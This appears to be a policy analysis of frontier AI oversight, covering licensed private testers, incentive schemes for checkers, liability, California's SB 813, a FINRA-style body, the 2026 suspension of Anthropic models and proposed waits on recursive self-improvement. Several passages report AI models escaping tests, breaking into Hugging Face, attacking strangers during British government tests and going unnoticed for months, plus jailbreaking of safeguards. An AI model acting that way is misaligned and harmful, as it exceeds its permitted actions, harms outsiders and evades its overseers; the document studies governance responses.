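1. The government sets the outcome, here "high confidence" that a model won't help such groups. Officials don't write the tests, so better tests don't have to wait for new rules.
2. It sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. The guaranteed customers should attract investors, as well as engineers who wouldn't work for a government salary.
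3. A group of experts licenses the companies whose methods achieve the outcome. Developers choose among them and can switch, so the testing companies compete to be cheaper and more efficient.
4. The government audits the testing companies and can suspend or revoke their licences. This is the main protection against capture, though rivals also have a reason to expose a company that wins customers by going easy on them.

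A testing company could hold licences in several countries, even if each country set different goals. A developer could then satisfy many governments through one testing company, without those governments agreeing on a common standard.

The scheme works best where the government can measure results. If self-driving cars overseen by one private regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will soon notice. Nobody can compare testing companies by counting biological attacks, so the expert group would have to judge whether their methods are good enough. That takes much of the expertise the government lacked in the first place, and Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need to hire more experts.

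Hadfield and Clark also hope that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. But the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so for critical risks the government would have about as many organisations to watch as before. They acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. Their scheme therefore looks more promising for AI in banking or cars than for the most capable models.

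### How to pay a checker

Careful testing costs money, and a private regulator may earn just as much without it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to work out how a government could make careful testing profitable.

In one model, a private regulator first chooses between good testing, which costs it one unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and poor testing, which costs nothing and catches no one. Two AI companies then race to build a valuable system. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster, and if caught, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. The companies can see how well the regulator tests before they decide whether to skip safety work. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator tests well.

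The government can pay the regulator in two ways. A "bounty" pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's profits are as follows.

| What the companies do | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, poor testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, poor testing |
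|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under good testing | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good testing deters companies from being unsafe. The regulator then catches nobody, so it collects nothing and still has to pay for its tests. A larger bounty doesn't help, since the regulator still doesn't collect it. Regulators learn to stop testing, and the companies become unsafe again.

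The vigilant payment solves this problem. When companies are safe only under good testing, a good regulator earns 0.2 and a poor one earns nothing. In general, the payment must be larger than

c / (1 − q²)

where c is the extra cost of good testing and q is the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe company. With c = 1 and q = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If poor regulators catch half of the unsafe companies, the payment has to exceed 1.33, so 1.2 would be too little.

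A regulator loses a vigilant payment if it misses unsafe behaviour, even if the behaviour did no harm. If the government instead paid a bonus for each year without an accident, a careless regulator would collect it almost every year, because disasters are rare. To apply the vigilant scheme, the government needs its own inspectors to find out what the regulator missed.

The vigilant payment can also become less effective when companies behave safely. If companies are always safe, a regulator that stops testing earns 1.2 instead of 0.2. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied whoever was doing well. Some regulators became complacent, which let unsafe behaviour return.

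A government agency deterred more unsafe behaviour than the market did when both tested equally well. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market under uncertainty, because the agency also slowed companies down when speed was worth the risk. That is a good reason to prefer the market for modest risks. But they find that over-caution matters little once a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders, so the agency's stronger deterrence should count for more when the risks are that severe.

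### Liability instead of approval

A government can also let companies act without permission and make them pay for any harm. Crawford gives the example of American factories, where injured workers in the early twentieth century usually had to sue their employers and prove negligence, and often lost. From about 1911, states passed workers' compensation laws that made employers pay for injuries whoever was at fault. This gave employers a financial reason to put guards on machines, and factories became safer without an official approving each machine. The laws were only one cause of the improvement. In coal mines, the economist Price Fishback found that fatal accidents rose after states adopted the laws, perhaps because the work was harder to supervise there than in factories.

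The cost of a factory injury is also small compared with an employer's wealth, whereas an AI disaster could cost more than the company responsible is worth. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If a $2 billion precaution halved the risk, it would save the public $5 billion on average but the company only $500 million, so the company would have no financial reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would improve its incentives only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

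*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) opposes liability for a different reason. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, thinks developers shouldn't pay for harm their customers cause. A phone company doesn't compensate the victims of a fraudster who uses its lines, and intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. Under liability, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the standard of care case by case. Victims would tend to sue whoever had the most money, and they receive only about half of what American courts award for such injuries.

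He would keep companies liable for what their own models do. His example is a model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. OpenAI's models did something close to this at Hugging Face a year later.

### Ball's alternative to a central regulator

Ball doesn't want a central AI agency either. Stigler worried mainly about pressure from the regulated industry, but Ball expects it from everyone whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single agency would give them all one place to lobby for rules such as requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. He also expects an agency to adopt new technology slowly and to run short of money. The office that enforces American export controls on AI chips has lacked funds even though both parties support its work.

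Under his voluntary alternative, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer that joined one would have a yearly audit, and in return nobody could sue it for harm customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdrew its certificate.

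The commission could be lobbied too, so Ball would deny it any general power to make rules. It could license private bodies, investigate them and close them down. If it revoked a body's licence, every developer that the body had certified would lose its protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient body.

Whether developers avoid lenient verification bodies depends on how likely the commission is to act against those bodies. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lenient body would save it $30 million a year in testing and delay. The developer has a financial reason to avoid the lenient body only if it sees more than a 15% chance each year of losing its protection. A commission may hesitate to expose half of the industry to lawsuits at once, so developers may feel safer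 with a lenient body as more of them use it.

The bargain also rules out lawsuits in the cases where they work best. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to incidents below, say, $500 million of damage. Victims could then still sue the developer over a catastrophe, when it may be unable to pay, but not over smaller harms that it could easily afford to compensate. Victims of those smaller harms could still sue the customer who misused the model, if they could find him and he had the money to pay. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues, by contrast, that complying with federal safety rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits at all.

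### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California's Senate Bill 813 was at first close to Ball's plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Under an early version, summarised in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and developers could have used the certificate to help defend themselves in civil cases. The January 2026 version would also have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission.

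Governor Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that by then it was only about 1,700 words long, and that its title no longer mentioned the commission, only "Independent verification organizations". The state will set up a framework for qualifying and designating these organisations, which will assess AI models, their risks and their safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law the first of its kind in the country.

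Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

These laws should make it easier for careful developers to find a credible checker, but careless developers need a further reason to hire one. Hadfield and Clark would make hiring one compulsory, and Ball would reward it with protection from lawsuits. For now, much of the demand for these organisations may come from the audits that Illinois will require. California could also require large developers to have a designated organisation review the safety frameworks they already publish, which would not require setting up an agency.

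### Credit ratings and lenient checkers

Stout (2026) warns in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that verification organisations would resemble credit-rating agencies, because the companies they assess would pay them. Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but from the 1970s the borrowers paid for them. Before 2008, a bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security could ask several agencies what rating they would give, then hire the most generous. A high rating was very valuable to the bank because many investors could buy only highly rated securities. In 2011 the official inquiry into the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

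Payment by the borrower explains only part of this. Agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. Companies paid for the ratings on their ordinary bonds too, but those ratings held up much better. Agencies had a long record of data on defaults for ordinary bonds, which came from thousands of companies, none of which was a large share of an agency's business. Mortgage securities were new and complicated, and a few banks brought most of the work. Frontier AI is closer to mortgage securities on each of these points.

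Hadfield and Clark put more weight on the lack of oversight. The government did not formally supervise the rating agencies, which were also largely safe from lawsuits over bad ratings. A government official would supervise licensed verification bodies, but the FAA also supervised Boeing's delegated certifiers and had too few staff to do it well.

Anthropic's framework deals more directly with who chooses the evaluator. It would require each large developer to hire at least one independent evaluator, who could see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish any disagreement. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

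Suppose three of four evaluators catch a dangerous flaw 80% of the time, and a lenient fourth catches it 20% of the time. If developers choose their own evaluator, they may all hire the lenient one, leaving a 20% chance that the flaw is caught. Random assignment raises the average chance to 65%. Also excluding the lenient evaluator based on its ratings raises it to 80%.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues provides good evidence for this kind of reform. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,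 and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Repeating an emissions measurement is also easier than agreeing on whether a model is dangerous, though a second evaluator could at least repeat the first one's tests.

Random assignment gives evaluators less reason to improve, because developers can no longer reward cheaper and better testing with more business, which is the incentive Hadfield and Clark rely on. The government could restore some of that incentive by giving highly rated evaluators more assignments, but evaluators would then work to please the raters. If officials reward visible rigour, evaluators may respond with longer reports, much as agencies did with environmental reviews.

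The United States came close to trying random assignment in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities. The final law only ordered a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, never adopted the idea. Large AI developers, like issuers of securities, would have reasons to resist losing their choice of evaluator. Anthropic's support therefore matters somewhat, even though its framework only says that agencies "could" assign evaluators at random.

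Stout would rather avoid licensed checkers. He points out that the checkers need the state to compel disclosure and withdraw certificates, so they rearrange government oversight more than they replace it. He suggests instead monitoring who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities, somewhat as banks must know their customers. That would help against criminals, but not against break-ins like those of 2026, which involved no malicious customer.

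### A single body modelled on FINRA

If there were only one verification body, developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that regulates American brokers. The brokers pay for it and the SEC supervises it, as SiliconANGLE explains. Mark Thomas had suggested a similar body for AI in April, and Google had adopted the structure in its policy framework in June, according to Lawfare.

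The body Demis Hassabis proposed would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous (The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*). The leading AI companies would fund it and supply most of the computing power and technical staff, while independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would lead its board. Hassabis told Axios he wanted it to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

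The idea soon had powerful supporters. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). This agreement among rivals might reflect a real danger, a shared commercial interest, or both.

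FINRA is independent of any one broker in large part because it has more than 3,000 member firms, and even a large one pays only a modest part of its budget. A verification body for frontier AI would depend on perhaps five to ten companies. Compulsory fees would stop a company from punishing the body by withholding money. But if the companies also lend it engineers and computers, they can influence what it is able to test, and the engineers may expect to return to their old employers.

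Those companies could also shape the tests to suit themselves, for instance by making them too long for a new rival to afford. Open-source representatives on the board would speak for smaller developers but might be outvoted.

The SEC is also an awkward choice of supervisor. Bloomberg's sources said it would oversee the AI body, and Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. That makes the SEC legally convenient, but it knows far less about AI than about the brokerage business. Even in finance, FINRA and the SEC failed for years to uncover Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, although he ran a brokerage they regulated.

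Courts may limit what a private body can do on its own. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a private body could examine a model and recommend blocking it, but a government agency would need the chance to review that recommendation before it took effect. The agency would need enough experts to do this quickly, or disputed releases would be delayed.

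Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, so a supervised body could give them legal cover to coordinate a slowdown in an emergency. But they could also use that cover to hold back new models for commercial reasons and keep prices high. The supervisor should therefore require published evidence of the danger and set a date on which the slowdown ends unless the government renews it.

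## Federal power to block AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No US law specifies when officials may block an AI model, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports. The department lifted the order within three weeks and never published it. Companies and members of Congress have proposed several ways to put such a power into law, but some of these proposals would leave the government very little power to block models.

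### The June suspension

The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone instead of trying to separate its customers by nationality. Its older models stayed available.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was on general release. Officials were worried because they thought people could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring the safeguards that limited its use for finding flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other models shared it, and complained that it had received no detailed written explanation.

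The directive's legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The act lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one so broadly, against every foreigner in the world. The act also exempts most export decisions from public comment and ordinary court review, so Anthropic had little prospect of a quick appeal.

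On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic restored access the next day, after a 19-day interruption. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No law required his approval, but for three weeks the United States had something close to a system of review and approval for one company's models.

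Nobody seems to have added up the cost to users. National Law Review points out that companies could lose service even if all their staff were American, and that they had to search their own software for automatic requests to the suspended models. But most could switch to an older model, so they lost only the extra benefit of the suspended models. If 100,000 business users each lost $20 of benefit a day, the suspension cost them $38 million. It would then have been worthwhile if it had about a 4% chance of preventing a $1 billion cyberattack. The public cannot tell whether the chance was close to that, because the government never released its evidence.

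OpenAI also came under pressure and delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, at first giving the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary rule-making, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The Anthropic case fits this description well. The order was secret, the company had no obvious way to contest it, and private talks reversed it. The quick reversal limited the damage if the order was a mistake, but a smaller company with less influence in Washington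 might have waited much longer. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the administration was singling the company out. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have judged whether it was.

The best argument for such orders is that they are fast. If a model really had given criminals a powerful new weapon, waiting for Congress would have been absurd. But a law could let officials act within a day and still require them to publish their reasons within a week or so.

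Officials also seem to have focused on the wrong danger. They feared people would misuse the models, but within a month of regaining its approval, Mythos 5 itself attacked strangers during the British government's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face days after its release. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of that break-in, and no control on releases would have stopped it.

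### Approval, advice and promises

In May 2026, before the suspension, some officials said they wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute called this an overcorrection. He argued that no regulator thirty years ago foresaw what people would do with the internet, and that strict rules then would have been disastrous. This is a good argument against making officials approve each use of AI, but a weaker one against testing models for a few catastrophic abilities, which doesn't require predicting what customers will want.

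Londono preferred to rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department that tests models before release under voluntary agreements with most frontier developers. An executive order of 2 June also asked companies for early access to their models. But Congress has never authorised CAISI (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. A House draft would make it permanent and provide $100 million a year for three years.

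In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join an Energy Department testing programme before release. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This would give the testers excellent evidence, but it would also put several companies' most valuable secrets in one place, where thieves and foreign governments would try hard to steal them.

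OpenAI proposed a milder version in a June 2026 blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and criticises line by line. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend changes, but it could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

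Khan mainly objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She also thinks CAISI would struggle to meet the deadlines on $100 million a year, mainly because experts are scarce and companies pay them far more than the government can. She suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late. Suppose a month's delay costs the public $300 million in lost benefits, and finishing the evaluation has a 0.5% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. The extension would then prevent $500 million of expected damage, more than the delay costs, and should go ahead. If most of the testing is already complete and the chance has fallen to 0.2%, the extension would prevent only $200 million, and the developer should be free to release. Automatic release, as under the 1938 drug law, treats both cases the same way.

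The blueprint prevents any single official from censoring a product, and a developer that ignored a published warning would risk its reputation and probably a lawsuit. That may be enough for most harms, but neither publicity nor compensation can undo the damage from a critical risk. Khan adds that there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, two of the main dangers CAISI would evaluate.

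The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, and the accord gives officials no power to act on anything an auditor might find.

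### Anthropic's blocking power

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a binding law two days before the suspension. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI to aeroplanes and wants testing modelled on the FAA's. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model if any of these risks was unacceptable. He admits regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and says Anthropic favoured only transparency until the risks became clearer.

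Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would catch the rich start-up with no revenue that escapes California's main duties. An agency could act on four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
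- the outside evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the framework suggests requiring the agency to go to court. If the danger was imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers would get a fast appeal. Under these rules, Commerce could not easily have singled out one company for a weakness that others shared.

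Another suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own judgment of the danger. If the developer and its evaluator both wrongly called a model safe, government experts who disagreed would first have to show that the evaluation was defective. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would also make a lenient evaluator more dangerous to the public.

In October Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that was weaker than this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The possible harm would also have to be about as large as in California's SB 53, at over $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's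 control. The bill left out automated research, the fourth danger in Anthropic's June framework. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

The word "imminent" could exclude the risks that matter most. A model with a 1% chance of helping someone kill a million people within five years has an expected death toll of 10,000, but a judge might not call the danger imminent. A model with a 60% chance of killing 60 people next month would qualify, though its expected death toll is 36. A test based on expected harm would avoid this problem, but judges would find it harder to apply.

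The main rival in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It too limits emergency restrictions to imminent catastrophic risk, but it has the government review them internally and gives the courts only a limited role while an order is provisional, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by a licensed private organisation. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who helps lead the House's work on AI, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself. Khan argues that this is practical because there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess without first building a private assessment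 industry.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for a law (summarised in a newsletter, *AI*, by Parekh, 2026). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, and could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would cover unreleased models like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which the June proposal covered only in part.

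An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to an employee's. Amodei bases the idea on the supervision of large banks, where government examiners work on the premises. An ordinary auditor sees what the company hands over, but an embedded evaluator could read internal messages, talk to engineers and notice that a model had changed since its last test. Nobody in the FAA offices responsible for pilot training knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS, and they might have learned of it with this kind of access.

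Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, including researchers from METR, according to Lorica (2026) in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it. A law could guarantee access and let evaluators take their concerns directly to the government, much as the 2020 aviation law lets Boeing's representatives speak to the FAA.

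Banking also shows how embedding evaluators in companies can go wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may adopt its assumptions, even when the company does not pay them. Moving them to a different company every year or two would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

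### What a 60 to 90 day wait costs and buys

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The new model may do safety and security work in the meantime.

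Suppose building a successor would take 180 days with only the older model's help, and the new model makes the work s times as fast. If the wait lasts W days, the company works at the old speed for W days and at the new speed after that. The successor then takes

W + (180 − W)/s

days, which is W(1 − 1/s) days longer than it would take without a wait.

| How much faster the new model makes the work | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
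|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 150 days | 152 days | 160 days | 165 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

The wait does little harm while AI helps researchers only modestly, but far more once AI does most of the research, which is also when people most need time to check what the new model is like. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

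But the formula holds only if the wait is shorter than the whole project. If the older model became good enough to build a successor alone in 50 days, the company could finish before a 90-day wait was over. With no wait, a new model that doubled the speed would have cut the time to 25 days, so the wait would delay the successor by 25 days instead of the formula's 45. A fixed wait therefore causes less delay as research gets faster, and the agency's power to extend it matters more than the choice between 60 and 90 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed wait is too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

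Experience from 2026 gives some idea of how long investigations take. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in learned a good deal in six days at OpenAI's offices, so even a 14-day wait has some value. But METR thinks that tracing such behaviour to particular training runs could take weeks or months, and some break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for about three months. A 90-day wait would help with problems like these only if somebody was looking for them, so the law should require particular tests during the wait.

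Holding back new models would delay useful AI and shrink the American lead over China. Amodei has delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January, and calls this "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait that applied to all of them would leave their order roughly unchanged. He estimates that they lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If each new American model arrived 45 days later and Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after four generations. The lead would shrink less if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, because Chinese companies would also get those models later.

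Suppose the 45-day delay costs $50 billion in lost benefits. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion. The delay would then break even if it cut the chance of such a disaster by half a percentage point for each generation of models. A reduction that large is plausible if the models are close to building their successors without human help, but much less plausible if they only help programmers write code faster.

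Officials would also have to decide what counts as helping. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks whether the rule would cover using AI to improve one step of training, or letting it run experiments and choose the best results. The exemption for safety work makes this harder, because a method for making a model follow instructions reliably may also make it more capable. Lorica still considers short delays for safety tests a reasonable compromise. The rule would be much easier to enforce if an embedded evaluator could check which models the researchers were using.

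### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff and argued that slowing down is not enough.

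Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make the best argument for a general halt. They say nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models one at a time is bound to fail. If they are right, this is a serious problem for every proposal that depends on evaluators, including Amodei's. The permanent ban has the same problem, because someone must decide whether a model surpasses human abilities, preferably before a company finishes training it. The temporary pause doesn't need such a precise test, so it is better suited to the ignorance Westover and Sheffield describe.

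Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that under a pause authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The concern about authoritarian states is a strong argument against a ban that binds only Americans, but an agreement with China would weaken it. The main disagreement is over whether companies can build powerful AI safely. Under the decision rule given at the start, a general ban is right if the probability of disaster is above a threshold, which may be very low. Evaluations are supposed to show whether a model exceeds it. If they can't, Amodei needs other grounds for his confidence that companies can build powerful AI safely.

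| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence | Deadline or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Commerce Department | Unpublished | No obvious appeal; lifted after talks |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; CAISI advises | CAISI's evaluation before release | Developer may release if CAISI is late |
| White House accord | Nobody; voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None |
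| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, possibly through a court | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant risk | Fast court review; emergency orders could lapse |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above a fixed level of harm | The judge decides before the model stops |
| FRONTIER Act | The government, in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review within the government, limited court review |
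| Sanders and Casar bill | Congress, by a general ban | Abilities above human level | Pause lasts until federal rules exist |

### Who would capture an AI regulator?

Most research on capture in AI policy covers influence over officials, and little of it covers officials who abuse their power. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 lobbying and similar advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine control of information. These counts show which channels the experts think about, but they don't measure how much each one changes policy. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) also warns that AI safety rules are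 at risk of capture, but its argument is theoretical.

One common theory is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, mass campaigns and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had marked by hand.

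Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. A small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information.

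This is useful evidence about public comments, but capture is probably least likely there, because anyone can read the comments and answer them. A company that wants a favour would do better to ask privately. Anthropic gave its October draft to lawmakers privately, and the public learned of it from a leak. Counting citations also doesn't show whose advice officials follow. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

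The draft drew strong criticism of Anthropic. Besides the high bar for blocking a model, it would have overridden some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By 30 November he was much harsher. He praised Amodei's new essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted did none of what the essay recommended. He also said the company's lobbying looked like that of a firm that wants as little oversight as possible.

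Anthropic said that the draft reflected its June framework, and later promised to rewrite parts of it. Amodei says one of his top priorities will be a law based on the five principles that leaves states largely free to adopt stronger protections. The company has also given something up for its position by delaying its next model and pausing general releases of new frontier models. But Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, so the delay is weaker evidence than publicly supporting a strict bill, which is the test Bullock proposes.

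Carpenter and Moss would recognise this as a documented attempt to influence a law to protect developers from a government veto, but they would not call it capture yet, because no policy has changed. If it succeeded, the result would be corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules and that most of Wei's experts feared.

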